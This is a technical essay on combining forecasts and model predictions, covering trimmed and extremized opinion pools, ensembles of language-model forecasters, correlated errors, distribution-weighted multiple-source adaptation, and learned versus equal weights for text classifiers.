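A trimmed pool drops the most extreme forecasts and averages the rest. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (2014) proposes this to counter the linear pool's tendency to become less confident as forecasters' central estimates move apart. Suppose five forecasters predict a quantity with normal distributions centred on 80, 95, 100, 105 and 120, each with a standard deviation of 10. The linear pool has a standard deviation of 16.4. Dropping the lowest and highest forecasts reduces the standard deviation to 10.8.

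For a yes-or-no event, trimming helps when a few forecasts are far from the others. The mean of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.3 is 0.78, but dropping the highest and lowest raises it to 0.88. However, the result stays within the range of the forecasts. The discarded forecast may also be the best informed, as with outliers in the COVID-19 hub.

### When extremizing makes forecasts worse

If two forecasters both give a probability of 0.8 based on the same evidence, extremizing with a factor of 2 raises the expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.18. Failing to extremize when their evidence is independent also raises the expected score by about 0.02. With log loss, extremizing wrongly raises the expected loss by 0.115, more than the 0.081 increase from wrongly leaving the forecast at 0.8.

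Extremizing also reduces accuracy if the forecasters are already overconfident. Baron and colleagues later found cases where the best factor was below 1, presumably because the original judgements were much too extreme. A forum post, *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, objects that the factor is an extra number for the analyst to choose, which creates room for overfitting.

Forecasts from language models show how much the right correction can vary. *AIA Forecaster* describes a system that searches the news and makes ten separate forecasts for each question. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and public datasets, the mean of the ten forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1140. Extremizing the mean with a factor of √3 (about 1.73), which Neyman and Roughgarden proposed in 2022, lowered the score to 0.1076. Fitting the correction to a different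 set of questions gave a smaller improvement, to 0.1104.

All ten forecasts came from the same system, so they probably shared much of their information. Yet the best extremizing factor in hindsight was 2.27, compared with 1.72 for the superforecasters. Pooled information is therefore unlikely to be the main reason extremizing helped. More likely, the system hedged too much on every run, and extremizing recalibrated its forecasts.

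A year later, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested Platt scaling, which also rescales the log-odds, on a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. This time the correction worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542, while averaging ten runs lowered it by 6.6%.

In some systems, the opposite correction works best. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, found that their language models were overconfident that events would happen. Their system therefore moves each average towards 0.3, halving the distance for averages above 0.3 and cutting it by a fifth for those below. For example, 0.7 becomes 0.5 and 0.1 becomes 0.14.

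Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found little need for either correction. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro, Murphy tested a rule that could shrink the average log-odds or leave them alone, and no shrinkage worked best in cross-validation. A separate recalibration, which could also have made the forecasts more extreme, did not clearly improve them overall.

### Combining different language models

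Combining repeated runs of one system by mean or by median makes little difference. In *AIA Forecaster*, a single run scored 0.1182, while ten runs combined scored 0.1140 with the mean, 0.1138 with the median and 0.1142 with a trimmed mean.

The choice of combining rule mattered more in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026), which combined fifteen different models. The models had no internet access, and the main test used 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended. The mean had a Brier score of 0.313 and the median 0.343, and averaging log-odds did worse than either. Two learned rules did better: a neural network scored 0.264 and a logistic regression 0.241.

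A forecaster with no information who always answered 0.5 would have scored 0.25, and only the logistic regression did better. The learned rules may therefore have beaten the mean by so much partly because they pulled overconfident forecasts back towards 0.5. That would also explain why averaging log-odds, which gives extreme forecasts more influence, did so badly.

Douven emphasises a different explanation, that the regression exploited differences between the models' errors. The size of a model's weight was related to how independent its errors were (rank correlation 0.48), but not to its accuracy (−0.08). Nine of the fifteen models had negative weights. A formula based only on the difference between Gemini Pro's and Claude Haiku's probabilities scored 0.243, almost as well as the regression. But this formula can only give forecasts between 0.27 and 0.73, so its success is also consistent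 with the first explanation.

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had far more data in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*. They divided 70 language-model forecasters from ForecastBench into 16 overlapping groups, each with over 1,000 shared questions, and formed 1,121 pairs from models that were weaker than the best in their group. They fitted the learned rules on half of each group's questions and tested every rule on the other half.

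| Rule for combining two models | Pairs that matched or beat the group's best model | Pairs that matched or beat both of their own members |
|---|---|---|
| Learned linear rule | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| Learned log-odds rule | 7.5% | 91.2% |
| Simple mean | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Mean of log-odds | 4.6% | 61.5% |

Learned weights clearly outperformed equal weights here, unlike in most of the economic studies. Estimation error was small because there were only two weights to fit and at least 500 questions to learn from. The random split also helped the learned weights, because closely related questions could appear in both halves.

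The learned linear rule is also more flexible than a linear pool. Its weights cannot be negative but need not sum to one, so it can lower every forecast at once, which is useful if models generally overestimate how often events happen. The learned log-odds rule can only move forecasts towards or away from 0.5, which may explain why it beat the best model less often. Peng and colleagues report that recalibrating individual models could not generally explain the gains, so combining two models did help.

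Combining a model with an outside source can help even if the model is less accurate than the source. *AIA Forecaster* tested this on 1,610 forecasts about events traded on a prediction market, where the price of a contract serves as a probability. The market's Brier score was 0.111 and the paper's system scored 0.126. A weighted average with about a third of the weight on the system scored 0.106. On a set of 76 market questions where the system was better (0.075 against 0.097), adding the market's forecasts made the system's score slightly worse, at 0.079.

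*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) tests a gate that combines a language model's forecasts with external ones. On 4,974 questions, the gate's Brier score was 0.0732, compared with 0.0757 for the recalibrated external forecasts.

### Correlated errors and the value of another model

If n forecasts have errors with equal variance σ² and the same correlation ρ between every pair, the error variance of their average is

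σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average is therefore as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) forecasts with independent errors. As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.2, averaging any number of forecasts is no more accurate than averaging five with independent errors.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 resolved questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. Three different companies built these models, but their errors had a mean pairwise correlation of 0.77. By the formula, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more similar models would raise this to at most 1.3. Removing questions whose answers were probably in the models' training data left the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78.

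Spiro contrasts this with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research. The comparison is rough because part of the correlation comes from the outcomes themselves. Two people who correctly give a coin toss a probability of 0.5 have identical errors, but neither has made a mistake. Still, all three models tended to overestimate how likely events were, and averaging their predictions can't remove a bias they share.

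Other kinds of models also make correlated errors. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) calculates that 28 models from the US COVID-19 hub could together have improved on a baseline by 97% if their errors had been unbiased and uncorrelated, but the actual improvement was 34%. Better models don't necessarily solve the problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found more strongly correlated errors among more capable language models.

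This is why adding models soon stops helping. In 11 of their 16 groups, Peng and colleagues found a pair of weaker models that matched or beat the best model when combined using the learned linear rule. Allowing three models raised the count to 12, but with four or five it was 11 again. Hindsight also raises these counts, because they include any group in which at least one combination succeeded on the test questions.

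The five-model comparison by Aitchison and colleagues shows that a model can add little when it is similar to one already included. On a score that gives 0 points for always answering 0.5 and 100 for perfect foresight, removing Grok 4 from the combination lowered the score by about 1.7 points. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because the other could largely replace it.

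Giving models different documents to read is another way to make their errors less alike. Li and colleagues gave several copies of one model the same half of the available documents and divided the other half among them. In their theoretical model, this lowers the correlation between two copies' errors from 1 to 0.5 if the shared and unshared documents contribute errors with equal variance. The copies then exchanged arguments and the documents they cited, but not probabilities, before the system averaged their final forecasts.

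On 250 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, the full system's Brier score was 13% lower than that of the strongest of nine alternatives. This figure may overstate the improvement, because Li and colleagues had set the final correction towards 0.3 using the same questions. They left the correction unchanged for 231 questions from another benchmark, FutureX, where the improvement was 18%. When every copy received all the documents from the start, most of the benefit of discussion disappeared. Results did not differ detectably between sharing 30%, 50% and 70% of the documents, which suggests that the copies needed some private evidence but not a carefully chosen amount.

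## Digit recognisers from three sources: when no fixed weights work

Most of the forecasters in the previous cases knew something about most questions, but a specialist model trained on one kind of data may do little better than guessing on another. Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2018), in *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation*, trained one network on photographs of house numbers and another on handwritten digits. The house-number network correctly identified 92.3% of the digits in new house-number photographs. The handwriting network identified only 15.7% of them, while guessing would get about 10%.

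In *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009) study how to combine such specialists, a problem they first posed in 2008. Each of several domains has one specialist, whose expected loss in that domain is at most a small number ε. The combined model will face a mixture of the domains, perhaps 90% house numbers and 10% handwriting, or the reverse. The analyst knows how inputs are distributed within each domain but not the proportions of the mixture, so has to choose one rule that works for every mixture.

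*A Discriminative Technique for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of hospitals that cannot pool patient records for privacy reasons but may still share trained predictors.

### Perfect specialists whose average is no better than a guess

Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang give an example with only two possible inputs, a and b. The right answer is 0 for a and 1 for b. Domain A contains only a, and domain B contains only b. Specialist A always predicts 0 and specialist B always predicts 1, so each is perfect in its own domain.

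If specialist A has a fixed weight of w and specialist B has 1 − w, the average is 1 − w for both inputs. When a and b are equally common, its expected squared error is

½(1 − w)² + ½w²

This is lowest at w = ½, where it equals ¼. Putting all the weight on one specialist raises it to ½. Always answering 0.5 also scores ¼, so no fixed weighting of two perfect specialists can do better than guessing.

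Averaging keeps its general guarantee here, since the specialists' own mean squared error on this mixture is ½. Estimation error does not cause the failure, so a longer record would not help. Recalibrating or extremizing the average would not help either, because the average is the same for both inputs. Each specialist gives the same output for a as for b, so no formula that uses only the specialists' outputs can distinguish the two, and the combination rule has to use the input itself.

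A second example, using log loss, has p domains, each with a single input and its own correct label, and each specialist always gives its own domain's label a probability of 1. A linear pool with fixed weights then gives the correct label in domain k a probability of wₖ, so its log loss there is −ln wₖ. The smallest of p weights is at most 1/p, so the loss in the worst domain is at least ln p, which is 0.69 for two specialists, 1.10 for three and 2.30 for ten. Equal weights achieve exactly ln p, so they are the best fixed weights for the worst case, but they give each of the p labels the same probability.

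Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models*, extend this bound to imperfect specialists. They consider models that assign probabilities to whole pieces of data, such as texts, and measure how far a model's expected log loss exceeds the lowest possible. If the domains do not overlap and specialist k has an excess loss of εₖ at home, a fixed weight of wₖ raises it to εₖ − ln wₖ. In the worst domain, the loss is therefore at least

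ln(e^ε₁ + e^ε₂ + … + e^εₚ)

The weights that achieve this minimum are proportional to e^εₖ, so the less accurate specialist gets more weight. With excess losses of 0.1 and 0.5, the best weights are 0.40 and 0.60, and the loss is 1.01 in both domains. The weaker specialist gets more weight because no other specialist can cover its domain, whereas an economist would normally give more weight to the more accurate forecaster. The penalty applies once per text, so it is small per word when the texts are long.

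### Weighting specialists by how likely the input is

The solution that Mansour and colleagues proposed in 2008, the distribution-weighted rule, gives a specialist more weight on inputs that are common in its domain. Let hₖ(x) be specialist k's prediction for input x, and let Dₖ(x) be the probability of x in domain k (or its density, for continuous inputs). The combined prediction is

h(x) = w₁(x)h₁(x) + … + wₚ(x)hₚ(x)

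with the weights

wₖ(x) = zₖDₖ(x) / (z₁D₁(x) + … + zₚDₚ(x))

The mixing parameters z₁ to zₚ are nonnegative, sum to one and stay the same for every input. By Bayes' theorem, wₖ(x) is the probability that x comes from domain k if the domains occur in the proportions z.

In the two-point example, the point a has probability 1 in domain A and 0 in domain B, so specialist A gets all the weight and the prediction is 0. For the point b, specialist B gets all the weight and the prediction is 1. The error is zero on every mixture, for any z that gives both domains some weight.

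If all the domains have the same distribution, the probabilities cancel and the rule becomes an ordinary average with fixed weights z, as Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2017) point out in *Multiple-Source Adaptation for Regression Problems*. Economic forecasters who all answer the same questions are roughly in this situation.

The choice of z matters when domains partly overlap. Suppose 80% of the inputs in domain A are a and 20% are b, with the proportions reversed in domain B. The right answers are still 0 for a and 1 for b. Specialist A still always predicts 0 and specialist B always predicts 1, so each now has a squared error of 0.2 on its own domain.

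| Rule | Prediction for a | Prediction for b | Squared error in domain A | Squared error in domain B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed equal weights | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Distribution-weighted, z = 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.053 | 0.201 |
| Distribution-weighted, z = 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

With z = 0.8 and 0.2, the error depends on the mixture and approaches 0.2 when most inputs come from domain B. With equal z, the error is 0.04 in both domains, and therefore on every mixture of them. That is far below the 0.2 that each specialist achieves in its own domain.

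### Why equal loss across domains gives a guarantee

Hoffman and colleagues prove that a suitable z exists if the loss is bounded and convex (such as squared error), the analyst knows the domains' distributions, and the right answer depends on the input in the same way in every domain. With that z, the rule's expected loss is at most ε plus an arbitrarily small amount on every mixture of the domains.

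The proof begins with a mixture whose proportions are z. The probability of an input x in this mixture is z₁D₁(x) + … + zₚDₚ(x), which is also the denominator of the weights, so the two cancel. Since the loss is convex, the combined model's expected loss is at most the z-weighted mean of the specialists' losses in their own domains, and therefore at most ε.

The next step is to choose z so that the combined model has the same loss in every domain. Its loss is then the same on every mixture of the domains, so the limit of ε applies to all of them. The analyst therefore doesn't need to know the true proportions, and z is not an estimate of them.

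Hoffman and colleagues show that such a z exists by defining an operation that multiplies each zₖ by the combined model's loss in domain k and rescales the results to sum to one. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this operation leaves some z unchanged, apart from small corrections that keep every zₖ above zero. That can happen only if the losses are nearly equal. In the overlapping example, one step moves the first mixing parameter from 0.8 to 0.51.

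The theorem doesn't provide a general method for finding z, and neither did the 2008 work. Hoffman and colleagues search for the z that minimises the gap between the highest loss in any domain and the z-weighted mean loss. The search may stop at a local minimum, but the analyst can check whether it has succeeded because the smallest possible gap is close to zero. The search succeeded on artificial data with known distributions.

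### Results on digits, office objects and reviews

The digit experiment used SVHN, a dataset of colour photographs of house numbers, and MNIST and USPS, two datasets of greyscale handwritten digits. Hoffman and colleagues trained a network on each dataset and used that network's features to estimate the density of the domain. They needed only 200 labelled images per domain to find z. For comparison, they trained a single network on all the data. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column is the mean over seven test sets: each dataset alone, each pair, and all three together.

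| Model | SVHN | MNIST | USPS | All three together | Mean of seven test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN specialist | 92.3 | 66.9 | 65.6 | 84.2 | 78.8 |
| MNIST specialist | 15.7 | 99.2 | 79.7 | 41.0 | 55.8 |
| USPS specialist | 16.7 | 62.3 | 96.6 | 32.9 | 46.9 |
| Equal weights | 75.7 | 91.3 | 92.2 | 80.7 | 84.0 |
| Distribution-weighted | 91.4 | 98.8 | 95.6 | 93.6 | 94.7 |
| One network trained on all data | 90.9 | 99.1 | 96.0 | 93.3 | 94.6 |

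Equal weights gave a higher mean accuracy across the three datasets than any single specialist. But on house numbers they were 16.6 points less accurate than the SVHN specialist, because the other two networks did little better than guessing. They were also less accurate than the SVHN specialist when the three datasets were pooled, since about two thirds of the pooled images were house numbers. The distribution-weighted rule stayed within one point of the best specialist on each dataset.

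The networks date from 2018 and the task is easy for current models, so the comparison between combination rules matters more than the accuracy figures. The 0.1-point difference between the distribution-weighted rule and the single network is too small to mean much. But the rule matched that network without retraining, which is useful when nobody can pool the data.

The gap was smaller in a second test, which used pictures of 31 kinds of office object from Amazon, a webcam and a digital camera. Equal weights had a mean accuracy of 81.6%, compared with 84.7% for the distribution-weighted rule and 83.6% for one network trained on all the pictures. The webcam and camera specialists were about 90% accurate on each other's pictures, so averaging them did little harm. Equal weights were only 0.6 points less accurate than the distribution-weighted rule on webcam pictures, but 5.5 points less accurate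 on Amazon pictures, where both of those specialists did poorly.

The third test was to predict the ratings of product reviews. Each specialist learned from word counts in one domain, without a pretrained language model. The table gives the mean squared error, averaged over ten repetitions.

| Test reviews | Specialist for that domain | Equal weights | Distribution-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen products | 1.46 | 1.62 | 1.45 |
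| DVDs | 1.78 | 1.84 | 1.78 |
| Books | 1.73 | 1.86 | 1.72 |
| Electronics | 1.50 | 1.62 | 1.49 |
| All four domains | – | 1.74 | 1.61 |

On the four domains together, the best single specialist had an error of 1.91, so equal weights helped a great deal. The distribution-weighted rule had an error 7% lower than that of equal weights. In tests on mixtures of two domains, it also beat fixed weights that matched the mixture's true proportions, which the analyst would not normally know.

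Equal weights therefore did more harm when the specialists did worse outside their domains. Much of what a kitchen specialist learns about language still applies to reviews of electronics, where its error was 1.69, compared with 1.50 for the electronics specialist. Far less of what a network learns from handwritten digits alone applies to photographs of house numbers.

### Estimated densities and unfamiliar inputs

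In practice the analyst has to estimate the densities, which is difficult for images and text. Hoffman and colleagues show that a similar guarantee still holds, with ε replaced by a larger number that grows as the estimates get worse. They argue that rough estimates are enough, since the densities only have to indicate each domain's relative importance.

The later study by Cortes and colleagues gives reason for caution about the distribution-weighted rule. The 2018 experiment had estimated the densities of reviews with simple language models based on pairs of words. The later study repeated the experiment with kernel density estimation, which places a small bump around each training example and adds up the bumps. The distribution-weighted rule then only tied with equal weights on the four domains together, at 1.65, and did worse on DVD reviews (1.88 against 1.75).

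The guarantee also weakens when the target is not a mixture of the known domains. In its simplest form, the new limit is ε multiplied by the largest ratio between an input's probability in the target and its probability in the closest mixture. If ε is 0.01 and the largest ratio is 5, the limit is 0.05. If the target contains inputs that never occur in any known domain, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee is useless.

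A better combination rule would not remove this problem. Suppose all the specialists are identical and wrong on 1% of inputs. If those inputs are five times as common in the target, every weighted average is wrong on 5% of target inputs. Mansour and colleagues use a similar construction to show that their upper bound is close to the best possible.

Density ratios can also be misleading on unfamiliar inputs. If an input has a density of 10⁻²⁰ in one domain and 10⁻²⁵ in another, the rule with equal z gives the first specialist 99.999% of the weight, even though the input is atypical of both domains. The full version of the rule adds a small uniform density. When all the domains' densities are much smaller than this added amount, the specialists get nearly equal weights, each close to 1/p.

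The right answer to the same input may also differ between domains. Hoffman and colleagues show that the ln p lower bound can then apply to one version of their rule too. They offer another version for this case, but its guarantee depends on how much the domains' answers differ.

### Replacing densities with a domain classifier

Cortes and colleagues replaced the densities with a classifier that estimates the probability Q(k|x) that input x came from domain k. Their weights are

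wₖ(x) = zₖQ(k|x) / (z₁Q(1|x) + … + zₚQ(p|x))

With equal numbers of examples from each domain, Bayes' theorem gives Q(k|x) = Dₖ(x) / (D₁(x) + … + Dₚ(x)). The denominator is the same for every specialist and cancels, so a perfect classifier gives the same weights as perfect densities. But the classifier's task is easier, because it may be able to separate house numbers from handwriting by colour alone, without estimating how common every possible image is.

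The classifier also learns from all the examples, while a density estimate uses only those from its own domain. With 6,000 images from each of three domains, the classifier has 18,000 to learn from. Training it requires a record of which dataset each image came from, but no digit labels.

In the digit experiment, the classifier raised the mean accuracy from 94.7% to 95.4% and matched the best specialist on each dataset. But Cortes and colleagues took the density version's 94.7% from the 2018 paper, which used 200 labelled images per domain to find z, while they used 1,000, so some of the gain may come from the extra labels. In the repeated review experiment, where they ran both versions themselves, the classifier reduced the error on all four domains from 1.65 to 1.59.

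They also predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, treating people with a doctorate as one domain and everyone else as the other. Averaged over the two domains, accuracy was 75.3% with the classifier and 73.3% with densities. The gain came from people without a doctorate, for whom accuracy was 80.5% with the classifier and 76.4% with densities.

A domain classifier doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Its probabilities must sum to one, so a classifier for house numbers and handwriting will still assign a photograph of a cat to one or the other.

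### Gates and density weights in 2025 and 2026

Some recent work applies the same idea to routing, which means choosing one model for each input instead of averaging several. *Domain Adaptation for Robust Model Routing* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) gives an upper limit on regret, the shortfall from the best possible choice of model, in a new domain. The limit is a weighted average of the best regrets in the known domains, plus a term that shrinks as the data from those domains grow. *Principled Model Routing for Unknown Mixtures of Source Domains* (2025) gives an algorithm with a performance guarantee for any mixture.

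The 2026 framework of Cortes and colleagues trains a gate to combine language models for Wikipedia, computer code and educational web pages. In this setting, the gate's weights resemble the probabilities that a text belongs to each domain. The three models had about 1.6 billion parameters each and stayed fixed while the gate learned. The combination had a test loss of 4.734, compared with 4.829 for a single model of 4.9 billion parameters trained on all the data. Both losses are high for language models of this size, so the result may not carry over to well-trained ones. The main comparison was with joint training, so it doesn't measure how much the gate gained over equal weights.

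In an artificial task with two domains, each number is followed by the next higher one in the first domain and by the next lower one in the second. When each domain supplied between 30% and 70% of the test data, the gate beat even a larger single model trained on the same mixture, but the single model did better when nearly all the data came from one domain. Cortes and colleagues therefore state that combining specialists is not guaranteed to beat retraining.

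In *Who to Trust?*, Kovalchuk, Son and colleagues (2025) compared density-based weights with equal weights, and varied how specialised the models were. They gave each of 20 models private images from only some of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. The models then predicted the classes of a shared set of unlabelled images, and each learned from the combined predictions. The researchers weighted each model on each image by how typical its output was of its outputs on familiar classes. They also tried a smoothed version that raises each density to the power 0.25 before computing the weights. If one model's density is 16 times another's, smoothing changes their weights from 0.94 and 0.06 to 0.67 and 0.33.

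The table gives the models' mean test accuracy, in per cent, after this training.

| Classes each model knew | Equal weights | Density weights | Smoothed density weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 21.7 | 39.5 | 38.3 |
| 3 of 10 | 41.9 | 59.4 | 61.0 |
| 5 of 10 | 65.3 | 69.0 | 71.4 |
| 7 of 10 | 72.6 | 71.2 | 73.9 |
| 9 of 10 | 75.4 | 73.2 | 75.0 |

When each of the 20 models was trained on two classes, on average only four had been trained on the class of any given image, and equal weighting gave the other 16 most of the influence. When each was trained on nine, almost all of them had been trained on the image's class, and equal weights did best. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, equal weights began to do best once each model was trained on 50.

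Kovalchuk and colleagues explain the reversal as a trade-off between bias and variance. Equal weights let uninformed models bias the result, but they also reduce random error the most. The part of the variance that averaging can reduce is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is 0.05 for 20 equally weighted models and 0.25 if four models share all the weight equally. Concentrating the weight on four models therefore helps only if the other 16 would add enough bias to outweigh the extra variance. Smoothing is a compromise between equal and concentrated weights, much like shrinking estimated weights towards equality in economic forecasting. It gave the best result of the three methods when models could recognise three, five or seven classes.

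## Product reviews and rumours: when averaging beats learned weights

Input-dependent weights helped most with the digit networks, because some of those networks were nearly useless on datasets other than their own. Text classifiers built on a pretrained language model differ less, because they learn most of their language ability before training on their own domain. *Transformer Based Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Wright and Augenstein, 2020) compared equal and learned weights for such classifiers. It tested them on a domain for which no classifier had seen any labels, so the distribution-weighted rule's guarantee, which covers mixtures of known domains, did not apply.

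The classifiers all started from DistilBERT, a language model that is tiny by current standards, with about 67 million parameters. The accuracy figures are therefore dated, but the comparison between the rules is still useful.

### Four ways to weight the specialists

The first task was to decide whether an Amazon review was positive or negative. The reviews covered books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen products, with 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews for each. The second task was to decide whether a tweet was spreading a rumour. The dataset had 5,802 tweets about five news events, including the Ottawa shooting and the Sydney siege, and about a third of the tweets were rumours.

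Wright and Augenstein held out one domain at a time for testing. They trained one specialist on each of the other domains and one shared classifier on all of them, so a test on book reviews used three specialists and the shared classifier. They combined the models' probabilities in a linear pool and compared four ways to set the weights:

- **Equal average.** Every model, including the shared one, gets the same weight: a quarter for reviews and a fifth for rumours.
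- **Searched weights.** The search draws a random whole number from 0 to 10 for each model and divides it by the total. Draws of 8, 3, 5 and 4 give weights of 0.40, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.20. The weights that do best on validation data then stay the same for every input.
- **Domain classifier.** The specialists' weights are a classifier's probabilities that the text belongs to each known domain. The shared classifier gets no weight.
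- **Attention.** Each model represents the text as a list of numbers. A learned formula compares the shared classifier's list with every model's list, and a closer match gives a model more weight on that text.

Wright and Augenstein trained the models jointly for the attention rule and one version of the equal average, and separately for the other rules. In joint training, each batch came from one domain, which stood in for an unknown one. The models for the other domains had to predict its labels together, while the domain's own specialist learned from the same labels directly.

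### What the scores show

The table compares the rules with a single DistilBERT classifier trained on all the known domains. Each score is an average over five training runs. F1, shown on a scale from 0 to 100, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged tweets that are rumours) and recall (the share of rumours that the classifier flags).

| Rule | Training | Reviews, accuracy (%) | Rumours, F1 |
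|---|---|---|---|
| Single classifier | – | 89.5 | 62.3 |
| Equal average | Separate | 90.0 | 62.2 |
| Searched weights | Separate | 90.0 | 61.9 |
| Domain classifier | Separate | 88.8 | 63.8 |
| Equal average | Joint | 89.9 | 64.1 |
| Attention | Joint | 89.6 | 62.2 |

On reviews, averaging the separately trained models beat the single classifier by half a percentage point, or about 40 of the 8,000 reviews. Searching for better weights did not help, and both input-dependent rules did worse than equal weights. Using a larger pretrained model helped more than any of the rules. A single classifier built on BERT, the model from which DistilBERT derives, reached 91.0%.

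On rumours, averaging the predictions of jointly trained models beat the single classifier on all five events. With separately trained models, averaging scored slightly below the classifier. Both versions used equal weights, so the improvement must have come from the joint training.

On rumours, searched weights had the lowest score of the six ways of mixing the specialists in Wright and Augenstein's table, but their text describes searched weights and simple averaging as the best. Wright (2022) repeats this description unchanged in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*, a doctoral thesis that includes the study.

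The fairest comparisons are between rules with the same training. Attention scored lower than the jointly trained average on every rumour event. The domain classifier beat the separately trained average by 1.6 points overall, but only because of the Ottawa shooting, where it scored 70.8 against 59.4. It was slightly ahead on one other event and behind on the remaining three.

### Specialists that agree too much

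Wright and Augenstein argue that the specialists were too similar for the choice of weights to matter. All started from the same heavily pretrained model, and training each on one domain may have changed it only a little.

To test this, they measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If half of all predictions are positive, two classifiers would disagree by chance on half of the reviews. Disagreeing on 5% of reviews would therefore give an alpha of 0.9, and disagreeing on 20% would give 0.6. On unseen reviews, the DistilBERT specialists agreed with each other considerably more than specialists built on convolutional networks did, an older design that here started with only pretrained word vectors.

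High agreement among the specialists limits how much the choice of weights can affect accuracy. If all their predictions are on the same side of 0.5, so is any linear pool of them. If they are unanimous on 95% of reviews, the accuracy of two sets of weights can differ by at most 5 percentage points. The same limit appears in the formula for combining two economic forecasts, where the penalty for a wrong weight is proportional to the variance of the difference between the forecasts.

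Shared pretraining may not be the only reason for the agreement. On a yes-or-no task, two classifiers disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, so the more accurate they are, the fewer cases they can disagree on. If two classifiers are each 90% accurate and make independent errors, they disagree on 18% of cases in a balanced dataset, which gives an alpha of 0.64. At 79% accuracy, close to that of the convolutional system, they disagree on 33%, which gives an alpha of 0.34. Some of the measured difference would therefore have appeared even if pretraining had not made the specialists' errors more alike.

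The explanation also explains ties better than losses. If specialists nearly always agree, the choice of weights makes little difference. This fits the review results well, since most of the rules were within half a point of each other. But on the Ottawa tweets, replacing equal weights with the domain classifier's changed F1 by 11 points, so the models must have disagreed often. Wright and Augenstein measured agreement only on reviews.

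### An earlier success for learned mixing

Guo, Shah and Barzilay (2018), in *Multi-Source Domain Adaptation with Mixture of Experts*, reported better results with learned weights on Amazon reviews. Their specialists shared a network that encoded the text but had separate output layers. For each known domain, the method measured how far a new review was from that domain's positive reviews and from its negative ones. A large difference between the two distances meant that the review clearly resembled one group, so that domain's specialist got more weight. If the differences are 2 for electronics and 0.5 each for books and DVDs, and the confidence scores equal these differences, a softmax gives weights of about 0.69, 0.15 and 0.15.

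The network learned these distances by treating each known domain in turn as the unknown one. Wright and Augenstein later adapted this procedure for their joint training. On one version of the review data, the mixture was 88.8% accurate without using any unlabelled reviews from the test domain, compared with 87.9% for a single model trained on all the known domains and 86.6% for the best model trained on just one.

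Guo and colleagues showed that a learned mixture can beat one model trained on the pooled data, which the equal average of DistilBERT models also did. They did not compare their weights with an equal average, so their result doesn't contradict Wright and Augenstein's. They mention that ordinary gates, which compute the weights from the input alone, did not give promising results.

Their clearest evidence that the weights mattered comes from another task, labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on. The known domains were emails, weblogs and Twitter. Tweets differ so much from other web text that adding them made a single model worse. The learned weights gave the Twitter specialist 5% to 6% on average, compared with a third under equal weights. When the researchers increased the number of tweets from 750 to 2,250, the single model's accuracy on one test domain fell from 89.0% to 86.9%, while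 the mixture's rose from 89.8% to 90.9%. As with economic forecasts, unequal weights are most useful when one source is clearly worse than the others.

### Whether learned weights transfer to a new domain

A rival explanation is that weights learned on known domains are wrong for a new one. A gate may correctly learn that the electronics specialist is best for reviews of chargers, but this is little help with reviews of novels. *LFME* (2024), a study of image recognition in unfamiliar domains, objects to learned weighting because the module that sets the weights must also generalise to new domains. It also objects to simple averaging, because models may contribute differently on new data.

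Wright and Augenstein's validation scores come from the known domains, so they are a partial test of whether poor transfer is the whole problem. If it is, learned weights should beat equal weights on those domains and lose only on the new one. The table gives each rule's lead, in points, over the equal average with the same training.

| Rule | Reviews, known domains | Reviews, new domain | Rumours, known events | Rumours, new event |
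|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searched weights | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Domain classifier | −2.9 | −1.2 | +1.8 | +1.6 |
| Attention | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −1.9 |

None of the rules follows that pattern. Searched weights did not beat equal weights even on validation data, the kind of data used to choose them, so there was probably little improvement to find. The domain classifier did worst on known kinds of review, where it should have been most reliable, probably because it relied mainly on one specialist. That specialist had seen only a third of the training reviews, and the others were also good at judging known kinds of review.

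The attention results on rumours give the rival explanation some support. Attention nearly matched the equal average on known events but scored 1.9 points lower on new ones. Every rule scored about 19 to 21 points lower on new events than on known ones, compared with a fall of only one to three points on reviews.

Newer studies in other fields show that poor transfer can be a serious problem. *ReForge* (2026) compares programs that choose the picture quality of streamed video. One program, RobustMPC, had the second-worst average score on the kinds of network used for training but the best on unseen networks. A rule that learned to avoid RobustMPC in training would therefore have excluded the best program for the unseen networks. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) tests four motion-planning models on unfamiliar maps. Even perfect selection among them would have gained little, and none of eight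 routing schemes reliably found the better models.

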